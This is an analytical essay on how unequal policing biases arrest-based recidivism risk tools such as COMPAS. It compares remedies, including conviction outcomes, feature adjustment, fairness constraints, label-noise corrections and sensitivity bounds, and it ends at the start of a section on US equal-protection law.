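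Counting convictions instead of arrests removes many arrests that lacked good evidence, but it doesn't remove the effect of being arrested more often. Suppose two people each commit 100 minor offences, and one is arrested twice while the other is arrested four times. If half of all arrests lead to a conviction, they have one conviction and two, so the second record is still twice as long. If heavier policing produces weaker cases, and only three in eight of the second person's arrests lead to a conviction, that person's average falls to 1.5 convictions, which is still more than the first person's one.

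The drawback is that the tool loses information about guilty people whose cases collapsed, for example because a witness withdrew. A developer who measured this loss by the fall in accuracy at predicting rearrest would probably overstate it, since past arrests predict later arrests partly because policing affects both.

The 2018 proposal also left arrests in the outcome. It defined recidivism as a rearrest for any felony or misdemeanour within three years, or a return to state prison for a technical violation (breaking a rule of supervision). Technical violations depend on how closely officers supervise a person, so including them adds a second kind of enforcement to the outcome. A developer could remove technical violations from the definition without losing any information about new offences that led to an arrest.

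A more selective remedy is to discount the arrests that depend most on police discretion. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that drug arrests are so racially skewed that developers should not use them. Suppose two people with the same conduct each have one arrest for assault, but one also has one drug arrest and the other has three. A full count gives them 2 and 4. Counting each drug arrest as a quarter of an arrest gives 1.25 and 1.75, and ignoring drug arrests gives 1 each. But a tool that ignores drug arrests also gives the same score to someone who has never sold drugs and someone who sells them every day.

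Removing a feature can introduce new errors. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) notes that tools without gender tend to overestimate the risk of recidivism for women and underestimate it for men. Pennsylvania kept gender as a feature in its risk assessment tool.

### Violent arrest as the outcome

In medicine, a developer can sometimes replace a flawed outcome variable with a much better one. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model underestimated true risk in every group, most of all for black, Asian and Hispanic patients, possibly because they had less access to doctors. The researchers could correct this because everyone in the survey they used had also taken a blood test. Criminal justice has no equivalent test for offending, so a developer has to choose between records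 that police and courts produce.

Many validation studies use arrest for a violent offence as the outcome. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* gives three reasons for this choice: arrest rates in recorded violent crime are lower for black offenders, police discretion is limited, and the racial mix of offenders described by victims in surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. From evidence of this kind, the criminologists Beck and Blumstein concluded that violent arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime.

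This is a good case for predicting violent arrest rather than any arrest. Doing so excludes the drug and disorder arrests that depend most on patrols and searches. But a matching racial mix shows only that the chances of arrest are similar on average, and clearance rates vary a great deal between places. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 20% probability of committing a simple assault. At those cities' arrest rates for simple assault, 26% and 54%, the Memphis resident has a 5.2% probability of being arrested for one and the Nashville resident 10.8%. A tool trained on arrests from both cities would rate the Nashville resident as about twice the risk if it had features that distinguished the two cities.

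The racial comparison is not fully settled either. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* describes a study by Lantz and Wenger, who also found lower arrest rates for black offenders overall. But when they looked only at crimes that black and white people committed together, the black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. That comparison holds the incident constant, but it covers an unusual set of crimes.

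A more practical problem is that the chosen outcome may be rare. Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing staff built a separate scale for crimes against a person, a category that includes simple assault. Only 11% of people were rearrested for such a crime, and the high-risk predictions were not accurate enough to meet the commission's standard. The low-risk predictions were right 96% of the time, but calling everybody low risk would still have been right 89% of the time.

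When the outcome is rare, a smaller share of high-risk flags are correct. If a flag is four times as common among people who are later arrested as among those who are not, it is right 73% of the time when the base rate is 40%, but only 33% of the time when the base rate is 11%. A rare outcome also gives the developer fewer examples to learn from. With 5,000 past cases and a rate of 11%, only 550 people have the outcome, and a narrower definition of serious violence would leave even fewer. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe this as a choice between plentiful data on any arrest and scarcer but more meaningful data on violence.

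Changing the outcome doesn't correct the criminal record, which is still longer for a person from a heavily policed area. If violent arrest has the same relationship to conduct everywhere, the model can learn to discount the longer record, but only if location is one of its inputs. Dropping location and changing the outcome can therefore work against each other. Suppose the developer could train the earlier linear model, with no difference in conduct between neighbourhoods, on behaviour itself. Without neighbourhood as an input, predictions for people under policing one standard deviation above average would be too high by 0.06. With neighbourhood included, the average error would be zero. The usual reason for dropping location is that policing distorts the outcome as well as the inputs, and this reason weakens as the outcome becomes less distorted.

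### Conviction as the outcome

Convictions have a different advantage, because a court has tested the evidence. In the earlier example of groups A and B, 30% of people in each group reoffend, and police arrest 40% of reoffenders in A and 60% in B. Police also wrongfully arrest 1% of the other people in A and 2% in B, so the rearrest rates are 12.7% and 19.4%. If courts convict 70% of the guilty people and 10% of the innocent people whom police arrest, the reconviction rates are 8.5% in A and 12.7% in B.

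Changing the outcome from arrest to conviction lowers the ratio of group B's rate to group A's only from 1.53 to 1.50. The courts have removed most of the wrongful arrests, but they cannot add the offences that police missed, which account for nearly all of the gap between the groups.

Courts can also make the gap wider. If more people in group B are in jail before trial and plead guilty to get out, the conviction rate among its guilty arrestees might be 80%. Its reconviction rate would then be 14.5%, or 1.72 times group A's. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai list available evidence and prosecutors' discretion among the factors that separate arrests from convictions, and either could vary by place or group. Verdicts also take time, so a developer must follow people for longer or miss some outcomes.

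Using convictions instead of arrests is therefore a good remedy when the main worry is arrests on weak evidence, as with the booking charges in San Francisco. It does little about unequal searching, because a search that finds drugs usually produces good evidence.

### Taking race out of every feature

Another approach keeps the outcome and changes the inputs until they carry no information about race. Johndrow and Lum (2017) do this in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* by finding each value's rank within the defendant's racial group and replacing it with the value at that rank in the whole population. Suppose a black defendant has four prior arrests, more than 70% of black defendants have, and a white defendant has two, more than 70% of white defendants have. If the 70th percentile for everyone is three, the method records three prior arrests for both.

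Counts need an extra step because many people share the same value. If 40% of a group have no prior arrests and the next 20% have one, each person with one arrest gets a random percentile between 40 and 60. Johndrow and Lum repeat the process 50 times and average the predictions, so that a defendant's score depends less on any one random draw.

A combination of features can reveal race even after each feature has been adjusted separately. For example, young people with long records might be more common in one group even if the groups have the same mix of ages and the same mix of records. The method therefore adjusts the features in sequence, ranking each person among people of the same race with similar values for the features already adjusted. In the Broward County data, the sequence was age, prior offences, three counts of juvenile charges, and sex. Age was adjusted because it differed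 by race, so two 25-year-olds of different races can enter the model with different ages.

Johndrow and Lum compared models trained on the original and adjusted features. Neither model used race as an input. With the original features, black defendants had much higher predictions, while with the adjusted features the distributions of predictions were nearly identical across races. The AUC for rearrest fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, partly because the method largely preserves the order of people within each race. The table shows the results when a predicted probability above 50% counts as high risk.

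| | Black, original | Black, adjusted | White, original | White, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 24% | 18% | 13% | 22% |
| High-risk predictions followed by rearrest | 71% | 75% | 67% | 63% |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 67% | 68% | 68% |

The adjusted model looks less fair by the test in the second row, which Northpointe applied to COMPAS. Johndrow and Lum reject both that test and ProPublica's because both rely on rearrest. They argue that a developer should assume there is no difference in reoffending unless there is good evidence of one.

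The method works only if unfairness in the data accounts for the whole racial difference in the scores. In Broward County, this means assuming that the chance of arrest was about 1.3 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The method removes too much if the true ratio was 1.1 and too little if it was 1.5, because at 1.5 black defendants would be less likely to reoffend than white defendants.

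Johndrow and Lum's method also does not correct for unequal policing within a race. Of two black defendants with the same conduct, the one from the more heavily policed district still has more arrests and ranks higher for risk. Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that rearrest may be biased within a race. Their method can protect several variables at once, so a developer could also protect neighbourhood, but not policing intensity, which the data do not contain. The method also requires a defendant's race to find their rank, which raises legal questions.

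### Fairness constraints

A fairness constraint is a condition on the predictions themselves. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply two common ones. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to receive a high-risk label. Equalized odds requires false positive and false negative rates to be the same across groups.

Equalized odds does not by itself correct for unequal chances of arrest, because it measures errors against the recorded outcome. If 12% of group A and 18% of group B are rearrested, a perfect predictor of rearrest would label those shares high risk and still satisfy equalized odds, even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

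Demographic parity ignores the outcome, so it can remove that distortion, but whether it should depends on conduct. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and a probation service has 800 places for close supervision. Some people have a 60% probability of reoffending and the rest have 20%, and the tool has features that distinguish these people as well as the two groups. Now consider two cases:

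- **Only policing differs.** Each group has 250 people of the riskier kind, and police arrest 40% of reoffenders in A and 60% in B.
- **Only conduct differs.** Group A has 250 people of the riskier kind and group B has 625, and police arrest 40% of reoffenders in both.

The service can fill its places from the highest score down, or apply demographic parity and take the 400 highest scorers from each group. The rearrest rates are 12% and 18% with either method.

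| | Reoffenders reached, no constraint | Reoffenders reached, parity | Rearrests among them, no constraint | Rearrests among them, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only policing differs | 360 | 360 | 186 | 180 |
| Only conduct differs | 480 | 420 | 192 | 168 |

In the first case, parity does not reduce the number of reoffenders the service reaches. Without parity, the service takes 550 people from group B and 250 from group A, but the extra people from B are no more likely to reoffend than those they displace. A developer who counts rearrests will still see a small drop under parity, from 186 to 180. In the second case, parity gives 150 places to lower-risk people in group A that could have gone to higher-risk people in group B, and the service reaches 60 fewer reoffenders. The rearrest count falls in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether parity has made the service worse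 at finding reoffenders.

### The COMPAS experiment

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the first case is closer to the truth for COMPAS. They first estimate how much race matters in ProPublica's data, using methods that try to compare black people with similar people of other races. One method gives more weight to people who are unusual for their group, a second matches similar individuals, and a third, called a causal forest, repeatedly splits the data into groups of similar people. The estimates ranged from 12.4 to 19.0, which they treat as percentage points.

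The article is less clear about what this gap measures. Its discussion describes a gap in recidivism rates between otherwise similar people, but its appendix gives the COMPAS score as the outcome and lists no rearrests in the main file. The estimate is therefore better evidence about COMPAS scores than about bias in rearrest. The text also states that the comparison controls for criminal history, but the listed variables include age, sex, marital status and custody status, and not prior arrests. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in criminal record.

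Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that their estimates resemble an 11-point racial gap that an earlier study found in pretrial detention, but they say this is "not conclusive proof" that biased arrests are responsible. The comparison is weak support in any case, because judges, not police, decide who is detained before trial.

They also trained a simple model on the same data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They take this increase as evidence that such models amplify bias, but turning probabilities into labels can have this effect by itself. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have high scores, and nothing else distinguishes people, a model that picks the more likely label will label everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second.

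Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then added constraints. Demographic parity reduced the model's accuracy in reproducing COMPAS's high and low scores by 31% for black people and 5% for others. In a more useful test, which started from a different unconstrained model, they compared the predictions with rearrests over two years. The article defines "false positive" inconsistently. The figures below use the definition in its conclusion, a low-risk label for someone who was a high risk, because only that definition gives a plausible rearrest rate.

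| Model | Black people labelled high risk | Others labelled high risk | Accuracy, black people | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, first test | 35.1% | 13.2% | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| Demographic parity | 2.3% | 1.4% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| No constraint, second test | 47.7% | 21.7% | 74.6% | 78.5% |
| Equalized odds | 25.1% | 10.1% | 74.2% | 77.5% |

The model with demographic parity equalised the groups by labelling almost nobody high risk. It identified 12 of the 262 black people who were rearrested, compared with 155 before the constraint was added. A tool that labels everyone low risk satisfies parity, so we can learn little from this result about a constrained tool that a court could use.

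The result for equalized odds is more favourable to the article's argument. Accuracy hardly changed, even measured by rearrest, but the mix of errors did. The number of people labelled low-risk who were rearrested rose from 151 to 261, while the number labelled high-risk who were not rearrested fell from 141 to 39. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs a missed offence against needless detention.

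Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and treat the increase in people labelled low risk who are later rearrested as desirable, because it offsets bias in the arrest data. This is hard to accept, because unequal policing distorts the data mostly by leaving some reoffenders unarrested, and a person who does have a new arrest has usually committed an offence. A constrained model could make up for missing some of the people who are rearrested by identifying more undetected reoffenders in the less heavily policed group, but these models labelled fewer people high risk in both groups. A better defence is their point that courts care most about violent crime. If most of the extra rearrests were for minor offences, the loss to public safety would be small, but the published figures do not separate them by offence.

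Its other argument, which applies even if arrests are unbiased, is that developers can often find several models with similar accuracy but different effects on racial groups. Choosing the one with the smallest disparity may involve little or no loss on any measure, so developers have a reason to search for alternatives before accepting that a fairer model must perform worse.

### When the groups really differ

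Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use diabetes screening to show how constraints affect decisions when groups really do differ in risk. They chose diabetes because blood tests are a good measure of who has it. Screening is worthwhile for patients with a risk above 1.5%, which includes 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. It would then screen some white patients whose risk is too low to justify the test, while missing Asian patients who should be screened.

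Requiring equal error rates causes the same problem. With a single threshold, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would equalise the rates at 0.7%, but would again leave patients in both groups worse off. Leaving race out of the model would also harm both groups, because about 14% of Asian patients would go without a test that should benefit them and 9% of white patients would have one they did not need.

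The example does not transfer directly to courts, because a high score there usually brings a burden instead of a benefit and no one has the equivalent of a blood test. Underestimating a group's risk still harms people. Most violence is between people of the same race, so if a constraint led courts to release more people who went on to commit violent offences, much of the harm would fall on the group it was meant to protect.

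The main disagreement is therefore over whether conduct differs by race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Surveys of drug use broadly support them, but the victim surveys behind Beck and Blumstein's conclusion, which do not depend on arrests, suggest otherwise for violence, at least nationally. Demographic parity is easier to defend in a tool that predicts any arrest, where drug and disorder offences account for much of what is counted, than in one that predicts only violence.

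Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness constraint could "overcorrect or undercorrect". In their view, it does not reduce public safety as long as it corrects by no more than the bias in the arrest data. To apply that test, a developer would need to know the size of the bias, which the constraint does not estimate.

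## Estimating offending from arrests with a statistical model

Some researchers try to estimate how much offending the police missed, either by correcting scores and labels or by modelling how offences lead to arrests.

### Dividing by the chance of arrest

If police make no wrongful arrests, the detection equation gives a very simple correction:

P(offence) = P(rearrest) / d

In groups A and B, 12% ÷ 0.4 and 18% ÷ 0.6 both equal 30%, the true rate of reoffending. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives the same identity for any data in which only some of the positive cases are labeled. Blumstein and Cohen (1979) had earlier worked back from arrests to crimes in *Estimation of Individual Crime Rates from Arrest Records*, to estimate how many crimes an individual commits each year.

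The corrected score is accurate only if the developer assumes the right value of d. Otherwise, it equals the true probability of reoffending multiplied by the true chance of arrest and divided by the assumed chance. The table shows the effect on the score of someone whose true probability of reoffending is 30%.

| True chance of arrest | Corrected score if the assumed chance is 10 points too low | Corrected score if it is 10 points too high |
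|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 26% |
| 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% |

An error of a given size in the assumed chance of arrest distorts the estimate of offending more when the true chance is small, and guessing too low distorts it more than guessing too high. *PUe* (2026), which studies this kind of correction for incomplete labels, reaches the same conclusion. This is a problem for drug offences, where the chance of arrest may be 2% or less. If the true chance is 2%, a guess of 1% would double the estimate.

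If the developer overestimates the chance of arrest by a quarter in both groups (50% and 75%), both scores become 24%, so the comparison between them is still right. If only group A's figure is overestimated, group A gets 24% and group B gets 30%, so the correction leaves part of the original bias in place.

Accounting for wrongful arrests requires the longer formula, (P(rearrest) − w) / (d − w). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of online content moderation, notes that this correction is exact when both error rates are known, and that false positives matter most when the true outcome is rare. Suppose people who reoffend have a 40% chance of arrest, and police wrongly arrest 0.5% of people who do not. If 30% of people reoffend, dividing the rearrest rate by 0.4 gives 30.9%, which is close to the true rate. If the outcome is a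 serious offence that only 2% commit, the same division gives 3.2%, which is about 60% too high.

The direction of the correction depends on the offence. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that robbery leads to arrest for 9% of black offenders and 17% of white offenders. Dividing predicted risk by these rates would almost double black people's risk relative to white people's. For drug sales, the Seattle figures would greatly lower it instead. A developer would therefore need a separate prediction, and a separate estimate of the chance of arrest, for each type of offence. Even then, dividing the predictions for everyone in a group by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged, so it doesn't correct for unequal policing within the group.

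### Correcting the labels during training

A developer can correct for label errors while training the model instead of adjusting its scores afterward. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) uses each group's label error rates to change the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss the model would have had with correct labels.

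If no arrests are wrongful and a share d of reoffenders are rearrested, the method counts each rearrest as 1/d reoffenders. To estimate the number of non-reoffenders, it starts with the people who were not rearrested and subtracts (1 − d)/d for each rearrest. For example, if 30 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 12 of them are rearrested, d is 0.4. The method then estimates 12 × 2.5 = 30 reoffenders and 88 − (12 × 1.5) = 70 non-reoffenders. If group B has the same size and number of reoffenders but 18 rearrests, d is 0.6, and the estimates are again 30 and 70.

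One advantage over dividing the scores is that this method requires knowing people's group only during training. The disadvantage is that 12 real cases count as 30, so chance differences between those 12 people have more influence.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including the COMPAS data. They treated recorded arrests as correct, flipped some of the labels at different rates for each group, and checked the resulting models against the unaltered arrests. All the models also had to satisfy equalized odds. With four groups defined by race and sex, the results were:

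| Training labels | Accuracy | Largest gap in error rates between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original arrests | 66.0% | 5.9 points |
| Flipped, no correction | 53.7% | 12.9 points |
| Flipped, corrected with the true error rates | 65.7% | 0.9 points |
| Flipped, corrected with estimated error rates | 58.8% | 2.5 points |

Estimating the rates loses more than half of the gain in accuracy in this table, so Wang and colleagues read it generously when they conclude that estimated rates work about as well as true ones. When they predicted violent arrest, correction with estimated rates left a gap of 7.8 points, compared with 7.2 points without correction. The artificial errors also ran in both directions, while unequal policing mostly makes reoffenders look like non-reoffenders.

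They also correct the fairness constraint, but their formula conflicts with their assumption that errors are random within each group. Suppose police arrest a random 40% of reoffenders, and a tool flags 60% of people with a rearrest and 20% of people without one. Because the arrested reoffenders are a random sample, the tool must flag about 60% of all reoffenders, but the formula gives 40% × 60% + 60% × 20% = 36%. A developer could use the corrected loss alone, since it does not depend on this formula.

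### Where the error rates would come from

Without an outside estimate of the error rates, some methods try to estimate them from the same data that contain the errors. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) sets out "anchor assumptions" for doing this. If some people certainly do not reoffend, their rearrest rate equals w, and if others certainly do, their rate equals d. The true average rate of reoffending, if known, can replace either assumption.

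Suppose the person with the highest predicted probability of rearrest in a group has a 62% probability, and there are no wrongful arrests. If this person is certain to reoffend, their chance of being arrested when they do is 62%. If their probability of reoffending is 80%, that chance is 62 ÷ 80, or about 78%. Nobody can tell from the arrest data alone which of these is correct.

In a supplement to their 2020 paper on biased labels, Fogliato and colleagues tried two such methods on the COMPAS data. One assumes that at least one kind of person in each racial group is certain to reoffend. The other assumes that people's features fully determine whether they will reoffend. Depending on the type of model, the first method implies a chance of arrest of 82–88% for white defendants and 88–93% for black defendants. The second implies 45–46% and 56–58%. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the results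 to false assumptions and poor predictions. Both methods also require the chance of arrest to be the same for everyone in a group, which cannot be right if some people commit one offence and others commit fifty.

Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the anchor assumptions were exactly true. When the recorded outcome missed 40% of positive cases and had no false positives, a model that did not correct for these errors was 51.4% accurate. A comparable model that did correct for them was 69.1% accurate with estimated error rates and 73.7% accurate with the true rates. Estimating the rates can therefore improve accuracy considerably when the assumptions hold.

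They also point out that the decision itself can change the error rates, which most correction methods ignore. When they reanalysed the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, they found that medical costs missed 39% of high-need patients outside the programme but only 13% of high-need patients enrolled in it, probably because enrolled patients saw doctors more often. Probation could have a similar effect. Suppose 30% of people reoffend under ordinary supervision and police arrest 40% of them, while close supervision cuts reoffending to 24% but raises the chance of arrest to 60%. Rearrests would rise from 12% to 14.4% even though reoffending fell by a fifth. A developer would therefore need a different d for each level of supervision.

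Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, present another method, from economics, for estimating unobserved error rates and apply it to miscarriages of justice. The method needs a variable that affects the true outcome but not the chance of an error, and that varies enough to make the outcome nearly certain at one extreme and nearly impossible at the other. For reoffending, the variable would have to change people's conduct without changing how police treat them. Housing and employment do not meet this condition. When the condition is in doubt, a weaker one still gives bounds on the error rates.

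A final option is to combine several imperfect measures. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) does this with cases from Prince William County, Virginia, between 2016 and 2019. The unobserved outcome is "pretrial failure", meaning a new offence or a missed court date. The model treats the recommendation of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument and the judge's decision as two imperfect measures of this outcome, and lets their errors differ by race. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software for models with misclassified outcomes. The weakness is that judges see the tool's recommendation, and neither the tool nor the judge observes what the defendant did afterwards. If both rely on a criminal record that heavy policing has lengthened, they will agree and share the same error.

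### A measurement model of offending and arrest

Mikhaeil and colleagues include offending in their model as an unobserved variable. They use the linear model of arrest and behaviour from the neighbourhood example, where α is the effect of policing on arrests, β is the relationship between neighbourhood and behaviour, and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests.

The researcher then gives each unknown number a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher knows about it before seeing the data. For β, Mikhaeil and colleagues used a bell curve centred on the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true value is 0.2, this means being 95% sure that β lies between 0 and about 0.4. Their prior for γ was equally narrow, but their prior for α was vague. Software then finds the combinations of values that fit both the priors and the recorded arrests, and averages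 the predictions over them.

The priors for β and γ have to be narrow because arrests do not determine either number. The difference in arrests between neighbourhoods depends only on the total α + βγ. With γ at 0.4, all three rows of this table fit the same arrests. The last two columns compare a neighbourhood whose policing is one standard deviation above average with an average one.

| α | β | Extra arrests | Extra offending |
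|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

The data also show the spread of arrests and how strongly earlier and later arrests are linked. That makes three known quantities, but the model has five unknowns.

When its priors were centred on the true values, the measurement model was more accurate than both ordinary regressions at every value of β that Mikhaeil and colleagues tried, and almost as accurate as a regression trained on true behaviour. The equations from the neighbourhood example show how much the ordinary regressions could be improved. The figures are squared errors in predicting behaviour, with α and γ both set to 0.4.

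| | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest model with neighbourhood | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Arrest model without neighbourhood | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Measurement model with exactly the right values | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

When neighbourhood has little to do with conduct, a developer can get most of the improvement by dropping it as an input. The measurement model's main advantage is that it avoided the systematic errors of both regressions, but it needed neighbourhood as an input to do so. Without neighbourhood, the model was slightly less accurate and its errors again varied with policing.

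### When the priors are wrong

Mikhaeil and colleagues repeated the exercise with the true β set at 0.2 and the true γ at 0.4, but with priors centred on the wrong values. A mistake in either prior made predictions less accurate. Getting β right mattered most for avoiding systematic errors between neighbourhoods.

According to the equations, the model's average error in a neighbourhood policed one standard deviation more than average is the assumed β minus the true β. A researcher who assumes 0.4 when the truth is 0.2 will overestimate offending there by 0.2, whereas dropping the neighbourhood feature would underestimate it by 0.06. The measurement model is more accurate overall than dropping the feature only if the assumed β is between about 0.1 and 0.3. The model is therefore worth using only if the researcher already has a fairly precise idea of how offending differs between neighbourhoods,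 which is much of what a court would like to learn from it.

A researcher who knows less can use wider priors, and the uncertainty carries through to the predictions. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for β, the model's estimate of offending in the heavily policed neighbourhood might range from 0.4 below average to 0.8 above it. This range reflects the researcher's uncertainty, but it doesn't help a judge.

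The method did better on diabetes, where good outside figures exist. Earlier research found that 16% of diabetics with health insurance and 29% of those without it had no diagnosis. In Mikhaeil and colleagues' model, a doctor diagnoses diabetes once its unobserved severity passes a threshold, which is higher for uninsured people. They chose the thresholds to match these percentages. For someone with a 14% probability of diabetes, these thresholds imply a probability of diagnosis of about 12% with insurance and 10% without.

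Mikhaeil and colleagues trained the model on diagnoses alone and checked it against blood tests. Its predictions were well calibrated for both insured and uninsured people, while ordinary regressions underestimated the risk, especially for uninsured people when insurance was an input. The model classified only slightly more people correctly (86.2%, up from 85.8%). For crime, the researchers call the relationship with policing "virtually impossible to quantify".

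### How much hidden reoffending would change a verdict

Even when nobody knows the chance of arrest, a researcher can work out how unequal it would have to be between groups to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues do this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. Their key quantity, called h here, is the share of white defendants who reoffended without an arrest. They again leave out wrongful arrests and assume, for simplicity, that police caught every black defendant who reoffended. More realistically, h can be read as how much more hidden reoffending there is among white defendants than among black defendants.

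For a given h, the results depend on what scores the hidden reoffenders had. The two extremes are that all of them scored low and that all of them scored high. In the Broward County data, an h of 12% would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Applying the formulas to ProPublica's figures gives these results for white defendants:

| | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, possible range if h = 12% | White, if arrests are a random sample of reoffenders |
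|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers who reoffend | 63% | 59% | 59–94% | 77% |
| Non-reoffenders who score high | 45% | 23% | 5–29% | 16% |
| Reoffenders who score low | 28% | 48% | 37–60% | 48% |

If the groups reoffend equally often, ProPublica's two gaps cannot disappear at this cut-off, whatever scores the hidden reoffenders had. The gap in false positives would narrow only if fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders had high scores, and the gap in false negatives would narrow only if more than 52% did. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one gap must be wider than it looks. Northpointe's defence would also be weaker, because if arrests are a random sample of reoffenders, a high score would be right for 77% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants.

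In this scenario, the error rates differ even though the base rates are equal. This complicates a popular reading of the impossibility theorems, that unequal error rates are a side effect of unequal base rates. The result assumes equal reoffending, which Fogliato and colleagues do not try to prove.

They also asked how little hidden reoffending would overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race. A standard test checks whether race still helps to predict the outcome once the score is known. COMPAS could fail this test if h were 4%, and at 7% it would fail whatever scores the hidden reoffenders had. Since 39% of white defendants were rearrested, these values of h correspond to police catching about 91% and 85% of white reoffenders, and every black reoffender.

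Another test compares rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS would fail it with as few as 20 hidden reoffenders, if all of them had a score of 8. If at most 10% of the reoffenders at any level could be hidden, it would take 30. A passed test is therefore fragile, but these numbers depend partly on statistical significance, and a handful of people at one score level makes little practical difference to anybody's risk.

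In Pennsylvania, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues found that a tool overestimated the risk of rearrest for white people. They had built it from records of people sentenced in the state between 2004 and 2006 and tested it on 55,031 others. An agency might respond by lowering white people's scores, which would widen the racial gap. But the tool could already be calibrated for reoffending if h were between 3% and about 13%. Under the test that compares score levels, calibration would require at least 1,001 hidden white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total, and at that minimum 879 of them would have to be in the top five levels. This shows only that unequal arrests could explain the apparent bias.

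The ranges are this wide because the analysis assumes so little. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. With an h of 5%, the true figure could be from 0.63 to 0.76, and with an h of 12%, it could be from 0.51 to 0.84. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes are unlikely, because hidden reoffenders are probably scattered across the scores.

The assumption about which group has more hidden reoffenders is a bigger concern. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* found lower arrest rates for black offenders in robbery and assault, so the extra hidden reoffenders for those offences may be black. The method can be applied to both groups, since each group's ranges depend only on its own hidden reoffenders. But a researcher would then need limits on four numbers (hidden reoffenders with high and low scores in each group) to determine the direction of the true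 gap in false negatives.

### More offending or more policing

Recent work has mostly refined the bounds. *Hidden Tails* (2026) deals with outcomes that are missing altogether, as they are for people a judge detained. It sets a limit, Γ, on how far the odds of the outcome can differ between observed and unobserved cases with the same features. If 20% of released people with certain features are rearrested and Γ is 2, the rate for similar detained people lies between 11% and 33%. Researchers have to choose Γ using outside knowledge.

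*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), which concerns unreliable ratings by AI language models, shows how limits on error rates, obtained from outside validation, can bound how common the true outcome is. The same reasoning applies to arrests. Suppose the best evidence puts the chance that a reoffender is arrested at 30–50% in group A and 50–70% in group B. With rearrest rates of 12% and 18%, reoffending lies between 24% and 40% in A and between 26% and 36% in B, so either group could reoffend more. To tell which does, a researcher needs to know only whether B's chance of arrest is more than 1.5 times A's, but a court that cares about the level of risk needs both chances.

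Statisticians call this an identification problem. Arrest data measure only the product of the rate of reoffending and the chance of arrest, so a larger arrest database would make the 12% estimate more precise without narrowing the range of 24–40%. More features or a more powerful model would also improve only the estimate of the product.

Even a sudden change in policing reveals only the proportional change in the chance of arrest, not its actual level. If patrols fell overnight, conduct stayed the same and group B's rearrest rate dropped from 18% to 12%, the chance that a reoffender was arrested must have fallen by a third. It could have gone from 60% to 40% or from 30% to 20%.

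*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, suggests placing more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as missing court or breaking parole conditions. The parole example is doubtful, since closer supervision uncovers more breaches. Using these outcomes also changes what is being predicted, and a judge who wants to know about new offences learns little from missed court dates.

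A small amount of data from outside the arrest records can narrow estimates of offending more than a large number of arrests can. If researchers interviewed a random 500 people from group A and 30% admitted a new offence, then allowing for sampling error, the true rate would be roughly 26–34% and a reoffender's chance of arrest 35–46%. Self-reports miss reoffenders who deny offending, which makes the chance of arrest look too high. If a quarter of reoffenders denied offending, the estimate would be 53% instead of 40%.

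## Legal limits on correcting for policing

Correcting for unequal policing usually requires knowing a person's race or where they live, and the law restricts how governments may use that information. Suppose two defendants have identical files, and each has an 18% predicted probability of rearrest. One belongs to group A, where police arrest 40% of reoffenders, and the other to group B, where they arrest 60%. Dividing 18% by the chance that a reoffender is arrested gives probabilities of reoffending of 45% and 30%. If a court holds a detention hearing for anyone above 35%, only the first defendant gets one. If the groups are racial, the court has treated the two defendants differently because of race.

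### Race as an input under the US Constitution

Under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, judges apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by race. The state must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied this test in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* and ended race-conscious university admissions. The case did not concern risk scores, but the same test applies to racial classifications by any government body, including a court.

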